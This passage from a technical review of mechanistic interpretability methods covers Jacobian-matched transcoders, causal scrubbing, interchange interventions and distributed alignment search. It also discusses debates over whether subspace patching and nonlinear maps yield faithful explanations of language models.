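The Jacobian of a layer is the table of how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. At $p$, the Jacobians for the first three inputs and outputs are

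$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the layer, each output depends only on its own input, while in the transcoder every output depends on all three. Olah therefore proposes adding a penalty on the difference, $\lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$. Computing both tables in full would be too expensive for a large model. However, the penalty is proportional to the average of

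$$\lVert J_{\text{layer}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v \rVert^2$$

over random vectors $v$, which is cheap to estimate.

With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, although the ordinary features stayed slightly distorted. Olah describes the result as preliminary and asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence. He also notes that a transcoder could get around the penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. Such features strongly influence the Jacobian but are barely active, so the sparsity penalty hardly affects them.

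A perfect match may not be desirable. Models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, and to spread each feature over several neurons that also help represent other features. Those neurons respond slightly to unrelated changes, which adds small entries to the Jacobian that a clean explanation should probably leave out.

Comparing Jacobians means comparing responses to very small interventions, so it goes a step beyond comparing recorded activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLP layers in Gemma 3 4B, a language model. Features that closely resembled a single MLP neuron accounted for most of the agreement. The remaining features agreed much less and varied more when the transcoder was retrained.

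This could mean that many transcoder features do not correspond to anything the model computes. But given Olah's point about shared neurons, a genuine feature might also match poorly because it is spread over many neurons.

#### Skipping a step

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to diverge from the network's mechanism, because each of their features can write to every later layer as well as its own. For example, one hand-built two-layer network computes ($a$ XOR $b$) AND ($c$ XOR $d$). Its first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced the output of both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs, but none of its second-layer features was active on any of them. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

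In the real network, cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation, so the transcoder had the right intermediate values but the wrong account of what caused the answer. The training objective encourages this error because letting an active feature write to another layer adds little to the loss, while activating a new feature in a later layer adds more. A transcoder limited to one layer at a time recovered the two steps.

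It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows the true steps. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder used over three times as many features in the first layer as in many later ones, but single-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. This is consistent with early features absorbing later steps but does not prove that they do.

### Differences that do not matter

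Some mismatches are harmless. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream, so halving the whole stream before the final LayerNorm leaves the logits practically unchanged, but the squared error between the original and halved activations would still be large.

For example, at positions after the first token, the output-trained end-to-end SAE at layer 6 produced activations that were on average 31% as long as the originals, compared with 92% for the standard SAE. If every activation had kept its direction and shrunk to 31% of its length, the cosine similarity would be 1, but the normalised squared error would be at least $(1 - 0.31)^2$, or about 0.48.

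To check how much of the mismatch came from this shrinkage, Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them. Agreement improved greatly for both kinds of end-to-end SAE, but the output-trained SAE still matched the later layers worst, so shrinkage explained only part of the mismatch.

Shrinkage in the middle of a model can also do some harm, because later layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and these outputs are now larger relative to what was already there. Whether a change of scale matters therefore depends on where it occurs.

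Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar mismatch between activation error and output error when they replaced the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B. One replacement kept only the most active neurons, around 50 at a time, and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. It had substantially higher squared error than transcoders, but its output probabilities were closer to the full model's. Adding further terms to the replacement reduced the squared error without making the outputs any closer. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, they trained the linear map partly to match the output probabilities, which may have given this replacement an advantage.

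### Matches that do not matter

Close agreement between activations can be equally misleading. System 3, the XOR system with a lookup table, has exactly the same intermediate values as System 1 but never uses them. Sun and Toneva prove a limit on how much two circuits' interpretations can differ when a linear map can predict each circuit's representation from the other's. Such a guarantee needs assumptions about how the representation relates to what the circuit does, because without them System 3 would be a counterexample.

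Language models also contain information that they barely use. Braun and colleagues examined the direction along which GPT-2 small's activations vary most just before layer 10. Much of that variation comes from the first token, whose activations are unusually large. At later tokens, the standard SAE accurately reconstructed the values along this direction, but the values reconstructed by the SAE trained on outputs and later activations had a correlation of only 0.262 with the originals.

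The standard SAE clearly does better when activations are compared. But when Braun and colleagues replaced the value along this direction at later tokens with one from another text, the model's output probabilities hardly changed. The KL divergence was 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 directions they tested. The standard SAE had hundreds of features pointing partly away from this direction, while the other SAE had almost none.

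## Comparing responses to interventions

Recording an activation gives its value, but a researcher has to change the activation to find out what depends on it. The two XOR systems, for example, have identical intermediate values, so recording those values does not distinguish the systems.

Interventions can also separate quantities that always vary together in the data. On ordinary IOI prompts, the S-inhibition heads' name signal and position signal always point to the same name, so recordings are not enough to tell which has more influence on the answer. Wang and colleagues compared the two signals by reversing one at a time.

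### The commuting condition

The equation that defines constructive abstraction is a commuting condition, which means that intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. How strict this condition is depends on which interventions the researcher allows. If the researcher can intervene only by choosing the input, and the explanation has only an input and an output variable, the condition reduces to an output match. Geiger and colleagues show that this case includes LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a complicated one's outputs near a chosen input. LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks with identical outputs, even if their internal mechanisms differ.

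Ablation adds one more variable, which records whether a component is intact. Geiger and colleagues point out that ablation experiments can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how. To describe how the network uses it, the explanation needs variables with several possible values, and the researcher needs a way to set them.

### Interchange interventions

Geiger and colleagues treat "interchange intervention" as a synonym for activation patching. In a test of causal abstraction, the researcher also makes the same swap in the algorithm as in the network, and uses the algorithm's output to predict what the network should do.

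They illustrate this with a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes $y_1$ (whether the first pair matches) and $y_2$ (whether the second does), then checks whether $y_1 = y_2$. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to carry out this algorithm, with three hidden layers of eight neurons. The test works as follows:

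1. Assign neurons to each variable. Here $y_1$ gets the first four neurons of the first hidden layer and $y_2$ gets the other four. The 16 neurons in later layers stay unassigned.
2. Choose a base input, such as (triangle, triangle) and (triangle, square), and a source input, such as (square, triangle) and (triangle, triangle).
3. Run the network on the source input and save the activations of the neurons assigned to $y_1$.
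4. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite those neurons with the saved activations.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. On the base input, $y_1$ is True and $y_2$ is False, so the answer is False. The source input supplies False for $y_1$, which makes the two variables equal and changes the answer to True.
6. Check that the network's answer has also changed to True, and repeat with other inputs and variables.

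Whatever activations the neurons have on an input stand for the algorithm's value on that input, so the researcher does not have to decide in advance which activations mean True. If the neurons have the same activations on two inputs but the algorithm has different values, the proposed assignment is already wrong.

With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and so 6,561 base-source pairs. Swapping both variables at once, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations. The hand-built network satisfied the commuting condition on all of them.

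Networks trained on real tasks rarely match an algorithm exactly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interpretability research on large models as aiming in practice for approximate abstraction. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. An exact abstraction scores 1. For an approximate one, the researcher has to choose a cut-off score and the mix of swaps to average over.

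The score depends heavily on which base and source inputs are paired. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap does nothing, and the score is ordinary accuracy. Random pairing can also inflate the score. In the shapes task, two randomly chosen shapes match a third of the time, so the base and source agree on $y_1$ with probability $(1/3)^2 + (2/3)^2 = 5/9$. A network that solves the task perfectly but ignores the neurons assigned to $y_1$ would still score 56%, because the algorithm predicts no change when the base and source agree on $y_1$. It would score zero on swaps that should change the answer, so researchers should report those separately. Some earlier work on approximate abstraction uses the largest discrepancy instead of an average.

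#### Finding the right neurons

A low score does not necessarily mean that the algorithm is wrong. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* (Stanford AI Lab) points out that researchers have to choose which assignments of neurons to variables to test, and may miss a real causal structure by testing the wrong ones. A variable may also correspond to a direction across many neurons, so that no group of whole neurons contains it.

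Distributed alignment search addresses this by learning a rotation of the hidden activations and then making the swaps along the new axes. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the shapes task, the algorithm was not apparent from its weights, but it was an abstraction of the network under a learned rotation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) cites later work that applied the method to large language models.

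A high score does not show that the algorithm is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues found two algorithms for XOR that passed interchange tests perfectly on the same network. Searching over rotations gives an algorithm many more chances to fit than a fixed assignment does.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test whether the output changes when an explanation predicts it will, while causal scrubbing tests whether the output stays the same when the explanation predicts that nothing important has changed. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) developed causal scrubbing in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* to evaluate claims about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. The same group's introduction to the method, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, explains that a hypothesis about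 a network implies which activations a researcher can replace without affecting the network's behaviour.

If the S-inhibition heads pass on only which name occurs twice and where it first occurred, replacing their output with their output on another prompt should make no difference, provided the same name is repeated and first occurs in the same position. The other name, the place and the object could all be different.

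The full procedure applies this reasoning to the whole network at once:

1. Write the hypothesis as a graph. It lists the components that matter, the information each one represents and the connections by which they use it.
2. Choose a reference prompt, whose correct answer will serve to judge the output.
3. Start at the output and work backwards. For each component that matters, choose a new prompt at random from those on which the information it supposedly represents has the same value.
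4. For every connection that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, choose a prompt entirely at random and use the activations from that prompt.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the inputs of each important component until the process reaches the input tokens. Each activation may then depend on several different prompts.
6. Compute the output and measure the loss (the prediction error) against the answer to the reference prompt. Average this over many reference prompts.

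The hypothesis passes if the average loss is close to the intact model's. Researchers usually express this as the share of loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when they pair the model's outputs with the answers to other prompts. A value of 1 means that scrubbing did no damage on average.

Causal scrubbing is much stricter than the standard circuit test, which replaces only the activations outside the circuit. It also replaces those inside, so the hypothesis has to be right about what each component represents. Redwood Research tried it on a small language model that performs induction and on a model that checks whether parentheses balance. According to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of reading notes, the first hypothesis about the induction heads recovered only 35% of the performance,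 and a revised one recovered 86%. Among other changes, the revision let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

#### What scrubbing can miss

Because the score is an average, errors in a hypothesis can cancel. The hypothesis about the S-inhibition heads is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that those heads also respond to the object in the sentence, which sometimes makes the model choose the wrong name. Suppose this is the only cause of errors and it happens with 1% of objects. Scrubbing replaces the heads' output with one from a prompt with a randomly chosen object, so the model still makes an error about 1% of the time. The average loss hardly changes, and the hypothesis passes. But the errors now occur on different prompts, and comparing the outputs prompt by prompt would show this.

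Cancellation can also occur between components if a hypothesis wrongly treats two heads with opposite effects as irrelevant. A researcher could catch this mistake by scrubbing the heads one at a time.

A hypothesis can also pass because it is uninformative. If the hypothesis is that every component matters and represents the entire prompt, the researcher cannot replace anything, so the score is perfect. A good score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis permits many replacements. Even then, two different accounts of the computation will get the same score if they permit the same replacements.

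### Two subcircuits of an XOR network

An informal study from 2026 examined whether interventions could distinguish between explanations that matched a network's outputs equally well. The experimenters trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, adding random noise to the inputs during training. The network was small enough for them to list all its subcircuits, meaning every choice of which neurons and connections to keep.

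Several sets of neurons gave perfect accuracy on the four possible inputs, and many of these sets were not subsets of one another. Most also stayed perfectly accurate with different choices of which connections to keep. Choosing the smallest circuit did not identify a single one, since some had the same number of connections in different arrangements. The experimenters decided to compare sets of neurons first, keeping as many connections as possible in each. The two leading candidates were subcircuits 34 and 44.

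The experimenters first tried harder output tests. When they added noise to the inputs, every subcircuit sometimes disagreed with the full network, but 34 and 44 did about equally well. On inputs near (0, 0), the output values of 44 seemed to follow the network's more closely, while 34 more often gave the same 0-or-1 answer. Stretching the inputs far beyond the training range, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), did not separate the two either.

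The subcircuits of a second network, trained with almost no noise, differed more clearly, but the differences did not make it clearer which one best explained the network. Subcircuit 44 was more robust to noise than subcircuit 47, while 47 did better on inputs outside the training range. Some subcircuits computed XOR more reliably under noise than the full network did.

The experimenters then returned to the first network and intervened on its neurons. If a neuron was in the subcircuit, they changed it in both the subcircuit and the full network and compared the changes in output. If a neuron was outside the subcircuit, they changed it only in the full network, whose output should have stayed the same if the neuron was irrelevant. They used values from the neuron's normal range and extreme values.

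| Neurons changed | Normal values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | 34 follows the full network slightly better than 44 | Most subcircuits pass |
| Outside the subcircuit | Little effect, so both 34 and 44 pass | Every subcircuit fails |

Subcircuit 34 had the better average over the four conditions, but its lead came mainly from one condition, and the experimenters did not consider the lead decisive. Extreme values inside the subcircuits were uninformative, probably because of the network's activation function, tanh. Tanh flattens out for large inputs, so very different subcircuits respond in the same way.

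The failures outside the subcircuits are harder to interpret. Nearly any neuron with a path to the output will affect it if someone changes the neuron's value enough, so these failures give little evidence about what the excluded neurons do in normal operation. The experimenters concluded that a circuit is not fully separate from the rest of the network, which is a reasonable caution for anyone who plans to edit the excluded neurons.

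The study used toy networks and gives no reason to expect the same pattern in a language model. It also assumes that each neuron in the subcircuit corresponds to the same neuron in the full network. The experimenters call this assumption natural but not necessarily correct, because removing the other neurons can change what the remaining ones do.

### Perturbing a replacement model

Researchers at Anthropic have used interventions to check explanations of much larger networks. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders to replace the MLP layers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and of a small 18-layer model. With the largest transcoder in place, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as before on 50% of a set of fairly difficult prompts.

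To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact substitute, the local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and LayerNorm factors at their values in the original run, and add the transcoder's errors back as constants. Every activation and logit then matches the original exactly on that prompt. The constants guarantee this match however wrong the transcoder's features are, so the match provides no evidence about the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the two models respond to perturbations.

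They summarise the local replacement model in an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path leads from "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and another leads from Jordan's name to features for basketball. To check such a graph, they proceed as follows:

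1. Choose a feature or a group of similar features, and change its activation, often to the negative of its original value.
2. Insert the changed contribution into the original model's MLP outputs over a range of layers, keeping the attention patterns fixed.
3. Let the later layers recompute their outputs.
4. Compare the changes in later features and in the output with those the graph predicts.

In the basketball example, suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features had a large effect on the output and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected of parallel paths. In an arithmetic example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed "36+59=" with 95. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given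 92, but the model answered 91.

Part of the agreement in these experiments is automatic. With attention frozen, one feature's direct effect on another follows from fixed weights, which the researchers also used to draw the graph. If feature A excites B and B excites C in the graph, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B. Checking whether C and the output also change is the real test of the graph.

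#### How well the responses agree

Ameisen and colleagues measured the agreement in two ways. First, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the effects on later features. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so the graphs ranked the effects fairly well by size. But the calculation leaves out the sign of each effect, so a graph could score well even if it mixed up excitation and inhibition.

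Second, they applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and to the original, and compared the changes in the two models' activations at each later layer. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the error would be at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ however well the sizes of the changes matched, so most of the error at this layer probably comes from differences in direction.

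Over the following layers, the directions of the changes drifted apart gradually, while their sizes diverged drastically, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen LayerNorm factors are the cause, since the original model can rescale its activations after a perturbation and the replacement cannot. Single-layer transcoders did about equally well on direction. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest versions their errors then grew slightly faster.

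These results support short stretches of an attribution graph more than long chains of features. They are also hard to reconcile with the success of many individual checks, which followed effects all the way to the output. One likely reason is that the individual checks are easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturbed whole groups of features, looked at the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They acknowledge that the graphs' predictions are much more detailed than these experiments can test.

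Neither kind of check covers attention. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. An attribution graph for that task would hold the name movers' attention fixed, so it would leave out this effect, and a perturbation with frozen attention could not reveal the omission. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar failure on multiple-choice questions, where the graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the prompt but did not explain how the model identified B as the correct option.

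The strength of the perturbations is also a concern. The researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations to change the model's output noticeably, because setting them to zero did too little. One group of features had only a minor effect at −1 times its original value but a clear effect at −5 times. The researchers think the features capture only part of the underlying mechanism, so a stronger perturbation is needed to make up for the rest. However, the transcoder's activation function never produces negative values, so these experiments put the features into states that do not occur when the model runs normally.

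## When the intervention itself creates the effect

An experimenter can put a network into an unnatural state even without extreme values. An interchange intervention uses only values from real runs, but if it changes a component's activations along only one direction, it mixes part of one run with part of another. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a mixture can open a path to the output that the network does not normally use. The output then changes just as it would if the experimenter had found the path the network does normally use.

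### A three-unit example

Their simplest case is a network that copies its input. On input $x$, its three hidden units take the values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3$$

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 has a strong connection to the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Unit 3 alone determines the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in values from a run on the input 5.

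| What the researcher patches | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The sum of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row uses the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations have a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$ on the input 1 and $5/\sqrt{2}$ on the input 5. The patch replaces the smaller value with the larger and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ alone:

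$$h_{\text{patched}} = (1, 0, 1) + \left(\tfrac{5}{\sqrt{2}} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is therefore 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. All the information about the other input comes from unit 1, but the patch writes half of the change into unit 2, which can affect the output. Unit 3 still holds the old input. This happens for every pair of inputs, so a researcher who looked only at outputs would find $v$ exactly as good as unit 3.

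### The same effect in GPT-2 small

The MLP layer in block 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which send the IOI position signal, and the name movers, which receive it. Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction in its neurons that carries the position signal. The layer has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on later computation, like unit 1 in the example.

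They found a direction that seemed to work, and checked it in three ways:

1. Split the direction into the part that later components can read and the part they cannot, then patch along the readable part alone. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on the disconnected part.
2. Patch the whole component. If the component really passes on the signal, this should have an effect too.
3. Compare how much the two parts vary between prompts. In an illusion, the readable part should vary little.

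For comparison, they ran the first two checks on a direction in the residual stream after the same block. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| Patch | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Readable part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Unreadable part only | 0% | 13.9% |
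| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Every direction in the residual stream is visible to at least one later component, so "readable" here means readable by the name movers' queries, which is a looser standard.

The MLP direction failed all three checks. Removing its unreadable part cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. On the third check, the unreadable part distinguished the two name orders much better than the readable part did. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since the test prompts used new names, objects and templates.

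Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, though a random layer cannot have learned to pass on a position signal. They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. The signal between those components also enters the layer's neurons, where some direction that has no effect on the layer's output will vary with it, and the layer's output weights can write in nearly any direction.

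They found the same pattern in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, patching a single direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared under the first two checks. They also showed that a popular method of editing facts, which makes a small change to one MLP layer's weights, is nearly equivalent to such an intervention in a range of layers. This may explain why the method works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. An edit is supposed to change the model, so it is fine for it to open a new path, but its success does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

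### The reply

Geiger and several other developers of distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, say that these effects are simply facts about distributed representations. (This is not the Wu who studied variance in circuit discovery.)

Unit 3 is supposed to be the real path, but the first check would reject it. The readable part of the direction (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this short vector changes the output by only 0.8 instead of 4.

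However, this result depends on the vector's length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and at that length the readable part of unit 3 has the full effect of 4. Wu and colleagues expected the rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but it removes the discrepancy. It also does so for the illusory direction, so the check doesn't wrongly reject unit 3, but it doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network.

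Their second objection is that the MLP direction changed GPT-2 small's preferred name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they consider a failure to find anything. A relative fall in the logit difference can be misleading when the difference is small to begin with. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model's choice stays the same. Here the average logit difference was about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually contribute to a signal, and three effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

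The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, and a direction trained on one pair need not work for any other. The matching algorithm is then just "return the other prompt's answer", which fits any model that gives the right answers.

#### What the two sides disagree about

The two groups agree on the algebra and report similar measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found that swaps changed the answer as predicted about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP neurons.

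Makelov and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues mainly about how to interpret an effect that appears only when someone changes one direction and leaves the rest alone. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP layer could contain two position signals that normally cancel until the patch separates them. They think this is unlikely, because it would have to happen in layer after layer and because the directions exist even with random weights. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure".

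The three-unit network shows why the algebra cannot settle this. Neither patch produces a state that occurs on any input. Patching the real path gives (1, 0, 5), and the other patch gives (3, 2, 1). The two patches still differ if the units are genuine parts of the network. After patching unit 3, units 2 and 3 hold 0 and 5, as on the input 5, while after the other patch they hold 2 and 1, which no input produces. But the output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, which is 5 both times. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction take over the role of unit 3.

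In a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP layer with the residual stream that bypasses it. Calling the patch's effect an illusion therefore assumes that components such as MLP layers and attention heads are the right units of explanation. Anyone who proposes a circuit of heads and layers already assumes this, so for them Makelov and colleagues are right that the patch gives the wrong account of where the position signal normally travels. The patch is still good evidence of what someone could make the layer do.

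### When a part does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turned the second check into a general measurement. At every site where they learned a direction, they also copied the entire state from the other run. This copying involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone.

It seems odd that copying part of a state could change the output more than copying all of it. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two states and $w$ the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each activation. For a direction $d$ of length 1,

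$$\text{effect of the whole state} = w \cdot \Delta, \qquad \text{effect along } d = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

These formulas are exact for a linear network and approximate otherwise. The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state, so one direction can exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. The largest possible effect of a single direction is

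$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\right)$$

In the three-unit network, $w = (0, 2, 1)$ and $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$. Copying the whole state changes the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Copying only the component along the most effective single direction, which lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, changes it by about 8.3. An algorithm trained to produce the largest effect would choose this direction over unit 3, and the output would overshoot 5 and reach about 9.3.

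DAS usually trains on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the answer from the other run becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the consequences on 90 tasks and 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the final state, from which the model computes its answer. Copying this whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. In 1,124 combinations of task and model, they found a direction with a larger effect than copying the whole state. The direction trained on cross-entropy exceeded the whole state's effect in 1,096 of these. Its typical effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model.

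They then changed only the training target. Starting from the same initial directions, they penalised any deviation from the effect of replacing the input, and the resulting effects were typically within 3% of it. The large excess therefore comes from the training objective, although the network determines how large it can get.

#### Inside the network

Tanyel and Ayvaz also examined 18,221 sites inside the six smallest models, where each site is one region of the sentence at one layer. Copying the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, copying the learned direction had a significant positive effect but copying the whole state did not. Most of the learned direction's effects at those 4,300 sites were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

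Patching some learned directions had a much larger effect than copying the whole state, at sites where the network does pass on a little information. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, judged film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Copying the whole layer-10 state at the verb from a review with the opposite opinion had about 10% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching only the learned direction had 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their original values, the direction's effect fell to 9%. Most of the effect depended on the patch changing where later heads attend, so the direction did not simply isolate the information already at the verb.

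These results undermine comparisons that rank methods by the size of their effects. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the comparison in six models and found that the excess at the sites DAS favoured accounted for essentially all of DAS's lead.

A direction can be right even if its effect is larger than that of the whole state, and wrong even if the two effects are equal. Makelov and colleagues had good reason to trust their residual-stream direction, yet it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole-state effect at each site, and they mostly did, but this would be expected whether or not the directions carried the right variable.

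### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

Connecting an algorithm to a network through a single direction is very restrictive. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without this restriction, allowing any invertible map $\phi$ of a layer's activations in place of the rotation that DAS learns. The researcher makes the swap in the new coordinates, then uses $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into activations.

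They prove that some such map makes any algorithm for a task fit a network perfectly, on every interchange intervention, if five premises hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
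5. The network solves the task.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third premises. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variables from them, even if the network never does. After a swap, the inverse map must produce a new set of activations, and the third premise guarantees that some set leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself and use the network only to produce the answer.

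The premises are idealised but fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second premise almost always holds for a transformer with random weights if one ignores rounding. They note that the third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice. The theorem establishes only that the map exists, not that it can be found from a limited set of examples.

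#### Aligning random networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks. In one experiment, the algorithm solved indirect object identification (IOI) with a single variable recording whether the subject is the first or the second name. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task in training. With a nonlinear map, every model matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps while its weights were still random. A random network has not learned to identify indirect objects, so the map must have supplied the solution.

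The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

Sutter and colleagues also trained a small network on the matching task of Geiger and colleagues, with vectors in place of shapes. Accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer with linear maps but not with nonlinear ones, so the drop need not mean that the variables were no longer there. Even a random version of this network reached over 80%. But an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first vector stayed near 50% with every map, so in practice Sutter and colleagues could not fit every algorithm to the network. They suspect that their nonlinear map was too small.

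#### Restricting the map

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. But networks apparently store some information nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss it. Linear maps can also create part of the effect themselves, since in some cases they were more accurate on swaps than the network was on the task.

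Another option is to report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity. Researchers who train small networks to read information out of activations have argued for years about how to trade accuracy against complexity, and they still disagree.

Testing on new inputs is more promising. The nonlinear IOI maps worked on unseen test prompts, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names, which a random split of similar prompts would not have revealed.

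Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest restricting the effect instead of the map, by requiring that the network itself produce the effect at that site. This would exclude the random Pythia models, because copying a whole layer from another run can only make a random network give its own answer to the other prompt, which will rarely be the right name.

### What makes an intervention good evidence

A successful swap shows that changing some activations in a certain way changes the output. To use it as evidence of how the intact model works, a researcher also needs to show that the path existed before the patch. Four conditions make that much more likely:

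- Most of the effect remains after the researcher removes whatever later components cannot read.
- Copying the whole state at the same site has a similar effect. If the learned effect is larger, the excess does not count as evidence.
- The direction or map works on inputs that differ from its training inputs in the relevant ways, and the same training procedure fails on a random network.
- In runs without a patch, the researcher can identify which components write the signal and which ones read it.

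The residual-stream direction for IOI does well on most of these. It passes the first two checks, and its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues also confirmed that the S-inhibition heads write to it. This evidence links the direction to a path that Wang and colleagues had already found by other means, whereas training alone could have produced the score of 140.7%.

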